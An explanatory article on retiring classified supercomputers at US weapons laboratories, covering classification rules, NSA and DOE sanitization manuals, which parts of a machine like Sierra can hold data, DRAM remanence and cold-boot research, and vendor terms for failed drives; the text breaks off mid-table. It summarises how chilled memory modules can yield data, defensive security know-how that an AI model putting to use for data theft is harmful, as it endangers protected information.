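# Decommissioning classified supercomputers and destroying their storage media

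## Why a classified supercomputer cannot be sold or given away whole

Decommissioning a classified supercomputer means retiring a machine that has processed government secrets and disposing of its parts so that no outsider can recover the data it held. In the United States, three nuclear weapons laboratories do most of this work: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, which retire a large machine every few years. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy (DOE), and contractors run them.

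The laboratories use these machines to maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. The United States stopped underground testing in 1992, and the yearly assessment of the stockpile now relies heavily on simulation. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) describes Livermore's calculations of how weapon materials flow and how they behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. Scientists run these calculations in large batches, with small differences between runs, to see how much an uncertain input could change the outcome. The results inform decisions on extending the life of weapons such as the B61 bomb and the W78 warhead. The input files for these runs have to describe the weapon, and the output shows how it would perform.

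A weapons laboratory cannot wipe the disks of an old supercomputer and sell it, as a university can with an old cluster. The machine's storage counts as classified until someone with the authority decides otherwise, and wiping does not reliably remove everything the parts have recorded.

### What "classified" means for a computer

Information is classified when an authorized official decides that its disclosure would damage national security. Executive Order 13526 sets three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how serious the damage would be. Officials call information classified under this order national security information.

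Restricted Data is a separate category defined by its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is Restricted Data from the moment it is created, unless the government removes it from the category.

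The Department of Energy (2011) described how Restricted Data differs in practice from national security information in its cybersecurity order, Order 205.1B. People need an extra access authorization to see Restricted Data. Leaking it can do more harm than leaking other secrets at the same level, so the department rated the loss of Confidential Restricted Data as a moderate impact and the loss of other Confidential information as low. National security information normally carries a date or event at which its classification lapses. Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date, so a laboratory cannot make a disk of weapon simulations unclassified by keeping it in storage.

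The secret is usually the data a computer has processed, not its design. Sequoia, a 96-rack IBM machine at Livermore, ran unclassified research for about a year before it moved to classified weapons work in April 2013, while Vulcan, a smaller machine of the same design, stayed on unclassified research. After the move, any part of Sequoia that could record data might hold weapon data. Nobody can practically read back every sector and memory cell to show that a part is clean, so security staff treat the storage at the level of the most sensitive data it has processed. The Department of Energy's *Media Sanitization Manual* (2008) similarly required a technician who wiped a classified disk to label it with the "most restrictive information group" it had hosted.

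### Data that outlasts deletion

Data remanence is data that remains on a medium after someone has deleted it, overwritten it or switched off the power. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that tells the operating system where the file is stored. Overwriting replaces the contents, but only in sectors the drive can still write to. A hard disk stops using sectors that begin to fail, and ordinary software can no longer reach them, so old data can survive there even when the rest of the disk is blank. For that reason, the Department of Energy ordered its sites to destroy any classified medium with data in bad sectors.

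In some kinds of memory, the trace that data leaves also depends on how long it was stored. For magnetic plated wire, a form of memory long out of use, the department ruled out purging if data had been stored in the same place for more than 72 hours. Otherwise, each overwrite had to stay in the memory longer than the classified data had.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified systems, includes even more equipment. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) covers monitors with an old image burned into the screen and printer drums that keep part of the last page printed.

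Unplugging a supercomputer clears its volatile memory, but non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power. The main memory is mostly dynamic RAM (DRAM), which is volatile, and NSA accepts DRAM as sanitized 60 minutes after all power is removed, including backup batteries. Disks, tapes and flash chips are non-volatile. So is magneto-resistive RAM, even though it is called RAM and works much like ordinary RAM. A supercomputer that has been unplugged for a day has therefore lost the data in most of its main memory, but its disks, flash and various small chips on its circuit boards may still hold data.

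Remanence is as much a problem for valuable unclassified data, such as AI model weights and checkpoints. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run, usually the weights plus the extra values needed to resume training. AI companies store both on the same kinds of disk and flash.

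### Clear, purge and destroy

Sanitization is the general word for making the data on a device unrecoverable. The usual American scheme grades it by the attack it has to withstand, and the 2008 Department of Energy manual has compact definitions of the grades:

- Clearing protects against a "robust keyboard attack", roughly what someone can do with the working device and recovery software. Overwriting is an acceptable way to clear a disk.
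- Purging makes the data unrecoverable by laboratory methods as well.
- Destruction leaves a medium that nobody can reuse as intended, and makes recovery virtually impossible or prohibitively expensive.

A cleared device can be reused, and so can some purged ones. A modern hard disk purged with a magnetic field cannot be reused, because a field strong enough to purge it also ruins the drive.

NSA uses "sanitization" more strictly. Its glossary defines the word as removing information so that it cannot be recovered "using any known technique or analysis". This includes removing labels and activity logs, and it leaves the device unusable, so no level of sanitization allows a wiped drive to return to service. The definition does not quite fit the rest of the manual, because NSA also accepts cutting the power as sanitization for DRAM, and the module still works afterwards. The manual's summary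 tables are also easy to misread. Their last column is headed "Destroy", but its entries describe how to handle what is left after shredding or burning, as unclassified waste or recycling.

### Sanitization, administrative declassification and release

An NSA office with a failed drive must follow three steps in a fixed order. The first is sanitization. Staff remove labels and markings, then use a method that NSA approves for that type of device, such as incineration or disintegration (cutting or grinding it into particles below a set size). They do this in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, so that anyone sorting through it would find fragments of many devices together.

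The debris stays classified until the owner, after weighing the risk, decides that the remains of a properly sanitized device are unclassified. This step is called administrative declassification, and it follows a verification and review under a separate NSA policy, number 6-22. NSA notes that the term is unrelated to declassification under Executive Order 13526. Administrative declassification applies only to the scrap, so any classified information the device held, such as a warhead simulation, stays classified.

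Release is the last step. The remains may go to disposal or recycling only after both earlier steps are complete, unless the responsible security officer specifies otherwise. NSA offices should also ask the National Cryptologic Museum whether a device has historical value, preferably before shredding it.

The middle step establishes who is responsible for the result. A shredder operator can attest that a drive went into the machine, but NSA leaves it to the owner to judge the risk and decide whether shredding was enough for the data on the drive.

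### Whose rules bind a weapons laboratory

NSA reissued its manual, Policy Manual 9-12, on 19 February 2026. The manual binds NSA's own offices, staff and contractors, so on its face it does not govern a disk at Los Alamos. NSA refers other people to their local security office for administrative declassification, and government contractors to the government body that oversees their industrial security.

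Many outsiders still use the NSA manual as a technical reference. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a web copy of a Defense Department checklist item on the improper disposal of classified drives, cites it alongside the Pentagon's information security manual. The 2008 Department of Energy manual allowed sites to use a November 2000 predecessor of the NSA manual as a supplement for classified media. NSA also publishes Evaluated Products Lists of the shredders, degaussers and other machines that meet its specifications, and updates them quarterly. Sites can use these lists to check whether a particular shredder is good enough for a particular kind of drive.

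The other common reference comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's civilian standards agency. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the second revision of NIST Special Publication 800-88 and replaced an edition of December 2014. It is meant to help organizations run a program for sanitizing media before disposal, before reuse, or before the media leave their control (Beard, 2025, *NIST finalizes updated media sanitization program guidance*). NIST treats reuse as a normal outcome, and its guideline covers techniques such as cryptographic erase, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. In 2008 the Department of Energy assigned NSA's manual to classified media and NIST's guideline to unclassified media.

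The rules that do bind a laboratory come down through DOE and NNSA. The Department of Energy (2024) issued its present cybersecurity order, Order 205.1D, on 30 April 2024. All the department's classified systems count under it as National Security Systems, the government's term for its most sensitive computer systems, and must follow the rules of the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). Several of its requirements bear on a retirement:

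- Sites must keep accurate inventories of their hardware.
- They must encrypt stored data on National Security Systems unless the head of the agency authorizes an exception.
- They must report any loss of classified information.
- A site that is planning to dispose of a system may ask to extend its authorization to operate, by no more than a year.

The department leaves procedures for sanitizing disks to the programs beneath it rather than setting them in the order, and it makes the NNSA Administrator responsible for an NNSA Baseline Cybersecurity Program. By statute, the Administrator can also set NNSA-specific policies unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them, so a weapons laboratory is subject to directives from both the department and NNSA.

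NNSA's own rules are in Supplemental Directive 205.1A, dated 24 September 2024, with an administrative change of 3 April 2025. Outsiders know of it chiefly from the contract for running Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *List of Applicable Directives* (2025) includes it among the rules the contractor must obey, and it was still on the list in January 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). NNSA does not appear to have published the text. A public summary of the previous version, NNSA's *Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017), gives no detail beyond a commitment to a risk management framework consistent with NIST, CNSS and DOE requirements.

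NNSA's current procedure for classified disks is therefore not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency uses NSA's methods unchanged, adds to them, or allows exceptions. Anyone with the right access who has to assess a machine's retirement should start with the directive and the site's approved plans.

Site security plans became more important in August 2026. Until then, the Department of Energy (DOE) set its requirements for protecting classified information in its *Information Security* order (471.6). *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), Order 470.7 of 5 August, replaced that order and seven other security orders. To get away from "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods", the department now requires each site to write a security plan that a designated federal official approves. An approved plan has the same force as a DOE order, and a contractor that breaks it can face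 civil penalties. Two laboratories could presumably meet the order with different disposal procedures.

A contractor's existing obligations stay in force until someone formally amends the contract, so contracts lag behind new orders. Fermilab, a DOE particle physics laboratory with no weapons role, had Order 470.7 in its contract from 18 August 2026, alongside the 2024 cybersecurity order. The January 2026 list for Los Alamos predates Order 470.7 and still includes Order 471.6.

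The federal rules that DOE's own rules sit under changed the same summer. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reported that a presidential memorandum of 12 June 2026 expanded NSA's authority over national security systems, re-established CNSS, and rescinded the governing directives of 1990 and 2022. According to the National Law Review, NSA's director may now issue binding emergency directives to any federal agency, and NIST's cybersecurity standards are the mandatory baseline for these systems unless CNSS provides otherwise. A CNSS rule could therefore make NSA's disposal methods compulsory at a weapons laboratory, even though NSA wrote its manual for its own people. DOE's 2024 order does not reflect this change either, and still relies on the rescinded 2022 memorandum for exceptions to the encryption requirement.

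### The cancelled manual of 2008

The latest full DOE procedure available to read is the *Media Sanitization Manual*, DOE M 205.1-6, which the department approved on 23 December 2008. NNSA's earlier *Clearing, Sanitizing, and Destroying Information System Storage Media* (2006) set a policy for the weapons complex until a general cybersecurity policy replaced it in May 2008. The Department of Energy's *Media Clearing, Purging, and Destruction* (2007) gave guidance to the whole department.

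The 2008 manual had tables of approved processes for tapes, disks, memory chips and office equipment. Staff had to track classified media that were no longer in use until they had destroyed them and documented the destruction. The Department of Energy allowed some reuse, but only inside the department. A site could overwrite a classified disk three times and move it to an unclassified system if it had done a formal risk and cost analysis, found no bad sectors, and kept tracking the disk until it was destroyed. Under the manual, sites could not donate or sell classified media to outside organizations, even after purging them.

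The Department of Energy gave its sites until 30 June 2010 to comply with its *Media Sanitization Manual* (2008), then cancelled the manual on 16 May 2011. The manual's catalog page now marks it as archived and lists Order 205.1B as its cancelling order. Under that order, sites still had to sanitize media from classified systems before disposal, but the manual's instructions were replaced by processes that the responsible federal officials approved and recorded in implementation plans. Cancellation did not by itself remove requirements already written into a contract, so the manual may have bound some contractors for a while longer.

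The document is good evidence of how DOE expected its sites to work around 2010, but not of what a laboratory must do now. People still come across it because it is public and detailed, but a site that cited it as its authority today would be relying on a document no longer in force. Its ban on outside sale is consistent with NSA's current method, which leaves no disk, tape or flash drive in working order. Under either text, a classified supercomputer's storage could not go to a new owner, even if other parts might.

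## Listing every part that can hold data

Before a laboratory can release any part of a classified machine, its staff have to find every part that could still hold data. Disk drives are easy to spot, but a large computer also has flash chips for firmware (the built-in code that starts and runs a device), small controllers that administrators use to manage each server, and spare parts that may have spent months in service before going back on the shelf. For each part, the inventory should record what data could have reached it and whether that data survives a loss of power.

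### One node of Sierra

Sierra, a classified machine that Lawrence Livermore brought into service in 2018 and has since retired, makes a useful example because the laboratory described its hardware in public. Like most supercomputers, it consisted of thousands of servers, called nodes, on a fast network. LLNL's *Using LC's Sierra System*, an old user guide from Livermore's computing center, lists the contents of a compute node. Each one was an IBM AC922 server with two POWER9 processors and four NVIDIA V100 graphics processors (GPUs), and it could hold data in four places:

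- The main memory was 256 GB of DDR4, a generation of DRAM, on 16 plug-in modules.
- Each GPU had 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM2), which is DRAM in the same package as the processor.
- The processors kept copies of recently used data in caches on the chips themselves. Each POWER9 had up to 120 MB of level-3 cache, made of embedded DRAM, and each V100 had about 6 MB of level-2 cache, made of static RAM (SRAM).
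- A 1.6 TB solid-state drive provided local storage.

A node's caches and 320 GB of DRAM are volatile, so they lose their data when the node is switched off, but its drive, which has five times the capacity of the DRAM, does not.

Sierra's 4,320 compute nodes held 1,105,920 GB of DDR4 on 69,120 modules, 276,480 GB of HBM2 on 17,280 GPUs, and about 6,900 TB of flash on 4,320 drives. LLNL's *Sierra*, the laboratory's summary page for the retired machine, gives the same combined figure for DDR4 and HBM2, 1,382,400, but in gibibytes, and a note on the page gives a more accurate total of 1.29 pebibytes, about 2% less. Published totals are fine for planning, but for the inventory itself staff have to count the parts in the racks and open the two drive bays that IBM built into every AC922 for ordinary disks or extra solid-state drives.

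The local drive served as a burst buffer, a fast place to put data on its way to slower disks. A program could save a checkpoint (the saved state of a simulation) there and resume computing while the system copied the file elsewhere. These drives may have received some of the most complete snapshots of weapons calculations anywhere in the machine. LLNL lists the burst buffer as "purged", meaning that the system automatically deleted users' files. This is different from purging as a level of sanitization, and the deleted data may well have stayed on the flash.

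A list of the file systems visible to users would have been an unreliable guide to the hardware. The login and launch nodes had the same 1.6 TB drive as the compute nodes, but users could not really use it, so it would be easy to leave out. The temporary directory, /tmp, looked like disk space but was in the node's main memory, and its contents were lost when the power went off.

### Beyond the compute nodes

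Sierra had 4,474 nodes, of which 154 were not compute nodes. These included login nodes, where people edited files and submitted jobs; launch nodes, which managed those jobs; file servers; and service nodes for running the system. Livermore's published hardware figures mostly leave these 154 nodes out, but one would expect them to hold user files, system logs and account data.

The network adds hundreds more items. Each rack of 18 compute nodes had two switches, which works out to 480 switches across 240 racks. Nine large "director" switches sat above them, each with 18 switch modules. Every node also had its own network adapter. A switch holds passing messages only briefly, in volatile memory, but it needs non-volatile memory for its firmware and configuration. On a classified network, the configuration may itself be sensitive.

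Most of Sierra's long-term data was stored outside its compute nodes. Its parallel file system, which all the nodes could read and write at once, used disks that usually sit in separate racks. Home directories were on another system, with snapshots and backups. Users could also send files to HPSS, an archive shared with Livermore's other machines, or move them between the classified and unclassified networks through a separate File Interchange System. Shared systems like these can remain in use after the computer is retired. The inventory should still list them and name who is responsible for them, so that the laboratory doesn't lose track of their data when the compute racks are removed.

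| Part | Data it could hold | After a loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Anything a program was working on; files in memory-based directories | Lost |
| Processor and GPU caches | Copies of recently used data | Lost |
| High-bandwidth memory | Data in use by the GPUs | Lost |
| Node-local drives and burst buffers | Checkpoints; output on its way to slower disks | Kept |
| Firmware chips | Start-up code and settings | Kept |
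| Management controllers | Event logs, settings, network addresses, possibly passwords | Kept in flash; lost from working memory |
| Identification chips | Serial numbers and hardware configuration | Kept |
| Network adapters and switches | Messages in transit; firmware, configuration and logs | Messages lost; the rest kept |
| Storage controllers | Data waiting to go to a disk | Kept if there is backup flash or a battery |
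| Login, launch, file-server and management nodes | User files, job scripts, system logs, account data | Kept on any drives |
| File-system disks | Input files, results, source code, backups | Kept |
| Tape archive | Anything users chose to save | Kept |
| Spares cabinet | Whatever reached the part in earlier service | Depends on the part |

### Statements of volatility

The small chips on circuit boards are the hardest parts to list because they have no label that a technician would recognize as storage. When staff cannot identify a device's memory, NSA advises them to ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility. NSA says this document lists the product's volatile memories, but anyone planning a disposal needs to know about the non-volatile ones even more, so the request should cover both.

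Server makers commonly provide both. The statement in Dell's *PowerEdge R750xa Reference Guide* shows what is left in a modern server after someone has pulled out all the drives:

- 32 MB of flash for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and another 4 MB for BIOS data.
- 8 GB of flash and a separate 4 MB chip for the management controller, a small computer that works even when the main one is off.
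- 256 bytes of CMOS RAM, a type of memory that usually depends on a coin battery.

A machine with as many nodes as Sierra would have more than 22,000 of these chips if each server held just five. Most are too small to hold much of a simulation, but an 8 GB chip can store much more than firmware.

A statement normally lists each chip's size, its purpose, whether users can write to it, and how to clear it. In Dell's statements, the column on user access shows whether user programs or the operating system can write to the chip "during normal operation". The answer is no for most small chips, but Dell's *PowerEdge XR11 Reference Guide* gives yes for the flash chip behind the built-in network ports. A chip marked "no" may still be writable, and one entry in a Dell statement for storage equipment adds that writing "requires specialized SW". A laboratory that worries about insiders can't assume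 that such a chip holds only what the manufacturer put there.

The column on clearing often shows that a part cannot be fully cleared. Dell's *PowerEdge XR12 Reference Guide* describes a function that removes logs and user data from the management controller, but users cannot completely clear the controller's 4 MB flash chip. No utility can clear the BIOS data chip, and clearing it would stop the server from working. Anyone who needs to be certain that no data remains has to remove or destroy these chips.

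Some parts write data to non-volatile memory when the power fails. Dell's XR11 server can take persistent memory modules, and it saves any pending writes to them when it loses mains power. Dell's storage controllers also have backup flash next to their volatile memory. If a technician unplugs such a server to clear its memory, some of that data may be saved to a chip that keeps it for years.

No single statement of volatility covers a whole machine. Dell leaves out optional components such as processors and storage controllers, which are documented separately, so a site may need a dozen statements for one model of server. Cisco warns that the parts it uses change with market availability and that its documents are not always up to date. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* even lists a memory chip on a fan board, which few people would think to check. It would be sensible to open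 one node from each delivery and compare the chips on its boards with the manufacturer's list.

IBM does not appear to have published a statement for the AC922, though a customer like Livermore could presumably have asked for one. Without a statement, staff can look up the part numbers printed on the chips. They should treat any chip they still cannot identify as non-volatile and send the board for destruction as a solid-state device, because a wrong guess could do far more harm than the loss of a used circuit board. NSA's Center for Storage Device Sanitization Research takes questions about devices that the agency's manual does not cover.

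### When cutting the power is enough

NSA's power-removal rule applies only to DRAM, SRAM and volatile FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips that must reload their design at every start. Staff must disconnect backup batteries as well as the main supply. According to the main text of NSA's manual, sanitization occurs "within 60 minutes" of removing the power, but the reference sheet at the back gives one hour as the minimum, so it is safer to wait the full hour. NSA also recommends holding down the power button after unplugging the equipment to drain the capacitors before anyone takes it apart.

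The condition about batteries matters because volatile memory keeps its contents as long as it has power. An attacker can read a processor's cache after a restart if the part of the chip that supplies it never lost power, and can preserve the contents of a DDR4 module with an external power supply. On a supercomputer, staff should look for coin batteries, battery packs on storage controllers and any uninterruptible power supply still connected to the rack.

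The rule does not apply to magneto-resistive (MRAM), ferroelectric (FeRAM) or resistive (RRAM) memory, or to any other memory sold as non-volatile RAM (NVRAM). Dell's storage controllers, for example, include a small NVRAM chip. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, warned about non-volatile memory modules that fit the same slots as ordinary DDR4. A technician therefore has to check a module's part number, because the slot doesn't show whether the module is volatile.

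### How long DRAM keeps data

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer rewrites every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) explains that most cells can hold their data far longer. This makes possible a "cold boot" attack, in which someone with physical access cuts the power, quickly restarts the machine or moves its memory to another one, and reads the data that remains.

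In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues made the attack widely known and measured how much time an attacker has. They filled part of the memory of six PCs, built between 1999 and 2007, with a pseudorandom pattern, cut the power for a set time, and counted the wrong bits when they read the memory back. At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the PC that lost its data fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, while the slowest took about 35 seconds on average.

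In these tests, memory that has lost everything has an error rate of about 50%. Each cell drains to a resting value of 0 or 1, depending on how it is wired, and a random pattern already matches that value in about half the cells. Only the other half can go wrong. If a fraction *f* of that half has drained, then

error rate = *f* / 2

An error rate of 41%, for example, means that 82% of those cells have drained and 18% still hold their original bit. An attacker who knows the resting values can pick out the surviving bits.

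Results from a 2003 laptop do not fit well with the 35-second figure. Its memory had an error rate of 41% after two minutes without power and 42% after six. Perhaps about a sixth of the cells that could drain had not yet done so, or perhaps the test pattern matched the resting values more often than expected by chance. If the first explanation is right, an hour without power would be a less comfortable margin for memory of that age.

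Temperature has a much larger effect on how long memory chips keep data without power. Halderman and colleagues cooled chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with upside-down cans of air duster. After a minute without power, at least 99.9% of the bits were still correct. They then kept one module in liquid nitrogen without power for 60 minutes, the unpowered time NSA specifies, and only 0.17% of the bits they checked had changed.

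NSA's rule specifies no temperature, but it clearly depends on the memory staying warm. That is a reasonable expectation in a guarded machine room, where staff shut the computer down and leave the modules in place for an hour. The rule would fail if an insider could cool the modules and carry them out before the hour was up. The laboratory should therefore control access to the machine during the wait and record when the power went off and when the first module came out.

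Partial decay is not enough protection either. Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES encryption key within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed, because computers usually keep other values derived from the key in memory. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, showed that a sentence became hard to read when 10% of its bits were wrong, but some outlines in a picture were visible even at 40%. Simulation output may be more like the picture, because its quantities vary smoothly.

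Newer memory generally loses data faster, at least when warm. Yitbarek and colleagues tested five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules, which lost a significant fraction of their data within three seconds at normal temperatures. When they cooled the modules to about −25 °C, 90% to 99% of the data survived a transfer of about five seconds to another machine. They also recovered disk encryption keys from a DDR4 system, even though modern processors scramble data before writing it to memory.

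3mdeb tested twelve DDR4 and DDR5 modules at about 18 °C. Most lost nearly all their data within a few seconds. The exception was a 4 GB Kingston DDR4 module, which had an error rate of 0.13% after an immediate restart, 5.8% after 20 seconds and 47.5% after 80 seconds. It reached 49.5%, which 3mdeb treated as total loss, after two minutes. An 8 GB module from the same product line lost nearly everything immediately, so a module's brand and generation are poor guides to how long it keeps data.

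All three modules in 3mdeb's desktop DDR5 computer reached 50% immediately, and no data survived on that computer in any test. Real decay could explain this, but so could a memory controller that changed its scrambling pattern at each start, so these figures are weaker evidence than the others. 3mdeb also ran each series only once and did not control the temperature.

In *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), 3mdeb advises waiting two minutes before leaving a computer unattended. The NSA's one-hour wait is thirty times as long, which leaves a wide margin for a module that retains data unusually long at room temperature.

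The main gap is that 3mdeb tested consumer memory, while servers generally use error-correcting (ECC) memory. Server firmware overwrites ECC memory at every start, so 3mdeb could not see what had survived. The overwriting does not protect a module that someone removes. Halderman and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put the module in a machine that skips this step, and that the error correction might even help recover the data. ECC modules store bits in the same kind of cell as consumer modules, so there is no obvious reason for them to hold data much longer, but the public tests do not settle the question.

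### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is also DRAM, so NSA's rule covers it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how long it keeps data after the power goes off. Researchers have studied other properties of HBM2 chips. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) looked at errors in one row of memory caused by repeatedly reading the rows next to it, and *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) measured electrical current.

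The chips in the 2026 study averaged about 54 °C when idle, warmer than any of the PCs in the 2008 experiments. Warm DRAM loses charge faster, so data in HBM should start to decay quickly once the power is off. HBM is also harder to steal than a plug-in module because it shares a package with the GPU. An attacker would probably have to take the whole GPU and power it up again within seconds.

These are reasons to expect the one-hour rule to hold for HBM, but it still needs to be tested. The 2023 study used circuit boards that give researchers direct control over HBM2 commands, with a heating pad and a fan to set the temperature. A laboratory could presumably adapt that setup to write a pattern to the memory, cut the power and check what data remains.

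### Traces left by long storage

Memory can also retain old data through physical wear, usually called imprinting or burn-in. If a cell holds the same value for a long time, the steady voltage can slightly change its transistors, and the change may still be measurable after the charge is gone. In *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices*, Gutmann (2001) discussed the physical causes, which include electrons getting trapped in a transistor's insulating layer and current gradually moving metal atoms along a wire. The Department of Energy's old 72-hour limit for plated-wire memory suggests a similar concern.

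In the 1980s, this effect caused encryption keys that had been stored for a long time in the SRAM of security devices to reappear almost intact when the devices were switched on. By 2001 this was much less likely with the chips then in use, but Gutmann still recommended moving keys to a new memory location every few minutes.

Researchers still study imprinting. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes earlier attacks that use the aging of transistors to reconstruct data that a chip no longer stores. These attacks typically require the attacker to run their own code or chip design on the device after the owner has erased it, which a buyer of surplus hardware could do.

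Waiting an hour does not remove this kind of trace. Heat may help. Gutmann (1995) wrote that several hours at 140 °C without power would clear DRAM and SRAM well enough to make recovery difficult. However, this advice is for chips that are now thirty years old, and few sites would want to heat thousands of modules.

NSA accepts power removal for these memories despite its strict definition of sanitization, and has not explained why. The risk is probably small for most simulation data, because a running program constantly changes what is in memory. Values that stay in one place for months, such as encryption keys or the weights of an AI model on an accelerator that runs only that model, are a greater concern. NSA allows sites to do more than remove power, so a laboratory worried about particular modules can still destroy them.

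## Keeping failed drives from going back to the manufacturer

Drives fail throughout a supercomputer's working life, and technicians replace them to keep it running, so some drives leave the machine years before it shuts down. Staff who count only the drives in the racks on the last day will miss all the replaced ones.

Most data centers send failed drives back to the vendor. Under an ordinary warranty, the customer reports a fault, the vendor ships a replacement, and the customer returns the failed drive or pays for it. The vendor can then repair the drive, claim credit from the company that made it, or find out why it failed. Some returned parts go back into use. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5 System* (2024), the specification for a weapons computer planned for 2027, allows the vendor to replace a failed part with a new or "remanufactured"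 one. Under such terms, a vendor could repair one customer's returned drive and install it for another customer.

### Why staff cannot wipe a dead drive

Every erase command goes through the drive's own electronics. A hard disk with a dead circuit board or a seized motor cannot carry out the command, so its data stays on the platters. A recovery laboratory can fit a working board, replace the heads that read the disk, or move the platters to another drive. When the controller of a solid-state drive fails, the flash chips keep their contents, and a specialist can remove the chips and read them directly. Piecing the data together is harder than with a disk because the controller scattered it across the chips. The laboratory that owns the drive also has no simple way to check what is left on it, since the drive no longer responds to read commands.

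A storage system usually stops using a drive once it has made too many errors, so many of the drives that technicians replace still partly work and may accept an overwrite. However, they are more likely than healthy drives to have bad sectors, which the overwrite can't reach.

Large file systems spread each file over many drives, so a failed drive may hold only fragments. This gives some protection, but a fragment can be big enough to contain a readable piece of an input file or a table of results. Drives inside compute nodes, such as those Sierra uses as burst buffers, pose a greater risk because each can hold everything its node saved for a checkpoint.

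The Department of Energy's 2008 manual required sites to destroy classified media that "cannot be purged" or that had data in bad sectors. A strong magnetic field could still purge a failed hard disk that could not be overwritten, but the manual also banned the release of purged classified media, so sites could not return even a purged disk for warranty credit.

The department did not require sites to track retired media containing sensitive unclassified data if they had protected the data with encryption that met a federal standard, but it made no similar exception for classified media. With a supporting risk assessment, a site could apply for an exemption from any of the manual's requirements for up to three years at a time.

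The department cancelled the manual in 2011. The documents the laboratories send to computer vendors are better evidence of more recent practice, although they show the terms a laboratory asked for, not necessarily the terms it signed.

### What the weapons laboratories ask of vendors

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia buy many of their mid-sized clusters together. LLNL's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020), for the second round of these purchases (CTS-2), includes the laboratories' answers to 60 questions from bidders. One bidder quoted the draft terms on failed field-replaceable units (FRUs), the parts that a technician can swap on site: "failed FRUs or nodes (except for nonvolatile media) will be returned". Under these terms, the vendor would get back failed parts such as power supplies, but not disks.

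When bidders asked what the exception covered, LLNL defined non-volatile media as anything that can store user or system information, including passwords and configuration data. The definition includes disks and solid-state drives, and potentially motherboards, network cards, storage controllers and the small management controllers on each server, but not ordinary memory modules.

The bidder who had quoted the draft terms also asked whether the exception covered factory-installed firmware on a chip. LLNL replied that it was concerned about media that could store management passwords, details of the system's configuration or similar data. A chip can therefore be a problem even if no user has saved a file on it. A password from a failed board could help an intruder if the laboratory used the same one on the thousands of boards still in service.

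LLNL did not keep every such board. A failed part with non-volatile memory could go back under two conditions:

- The vendor had to supply a statement of volatility for the part.
- If the part held user data, the laboratories' security staff had to review and approve the steps for clearing it.

The laboratories said they preferred to return as many parts as their security procedures allowed, and had done so successfully. This is looser than a strict reading of the 2008 manual, in which the Department of Energy counted memory chips as storage media, so that a board whose flash chip had held classified data could not leave the department even after purging. Security staff may have judged that most boards hold only unclassified settings, or the sites may have had more discretion once the manual was no longer in force.

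Each laboratory has its own security plan, and LLNL warned bidders that the plans could differ slightly. For CTS-2, the three laboratories promised to work with the chosen vendor so that all of them would approve the same statements of volatility. This could save a lot of work, because the laboratories had bought about 104 building blocks, called scalable units, in the previous round and expected to buy at least as many again. At 162 nodes per unit, LLNL's example, 104 units would have about 16,800 nodes, nearly four times as many as Sierra. The approved statements would also help when the laboratories retired the clusters, because staff would already know which boards could keep data.

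In its maintenance terms for ATS-5, Los Alamos National Laboratory does not say who keeps a failed drive. It requires the vendor to repair or replace failing hardware at the vendor's expense, and it mentions storage media only in an option for removing the machine at the end of its life. The laboratory presumably relies on its security rules, or on the final contract, to prevent drives from being returned. A bidder who priced maintenance from these terms alone might assume that the vendor would get failed drives back.

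### Terms at unclassified centers

The clearest clause on failed drives comes from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, which runs large unclassified machines for the Department of Energy. In the requirements for its next system, OLCF (2024) told bidders that non-volatile media had to be "retained at the system site" until they were destroyed or cryptographically erased. The clause covers disks and flash removed during regular maintenance as well as those left at decommissioning.

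Cryptographic erasure gives Oak Ridge an alternative to destroying drives, but it may not work on a dead one. If the drive stores its own encryption key and no longer accepts commands, staff can't delete the key. They would need to have stored the key outside the drive.

Read literally, the Oak Ridge clause is stricter than the CTS-2 terms because OLCF defines non-volatile memory broadly enough to include the firmware chip on a motherboard. Oak Ridge would have to keep nearly every failed board, while the weapons laboratories could return some of theirs. Oak Ridge probably meant only disks and flash drives, and a more precise definition would have made clear whether the clause covers boards.

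The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, also runs unclassified machines. NERSC (2024) described a detailed maintenance plan for its next system, with no rule on keeping failed drives. Its option for removing the machine matches the one for ATS-5 almost word for word, except that Berkeley would accept storage media that the vendor had "wiped or destroyed", while Los Alamos would accept only destruction. Because the wording is otherwise so close, the difference looks deliberate. Both options let the laboratory ask for the media back, and neither laboratory has to buy the option.

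| Purchase | Failed drives | Failed boards with non-volatile memory | Spare parts on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTS-2 (LLNL) | Not returned | Returned if security staff approve | Enough for one week |
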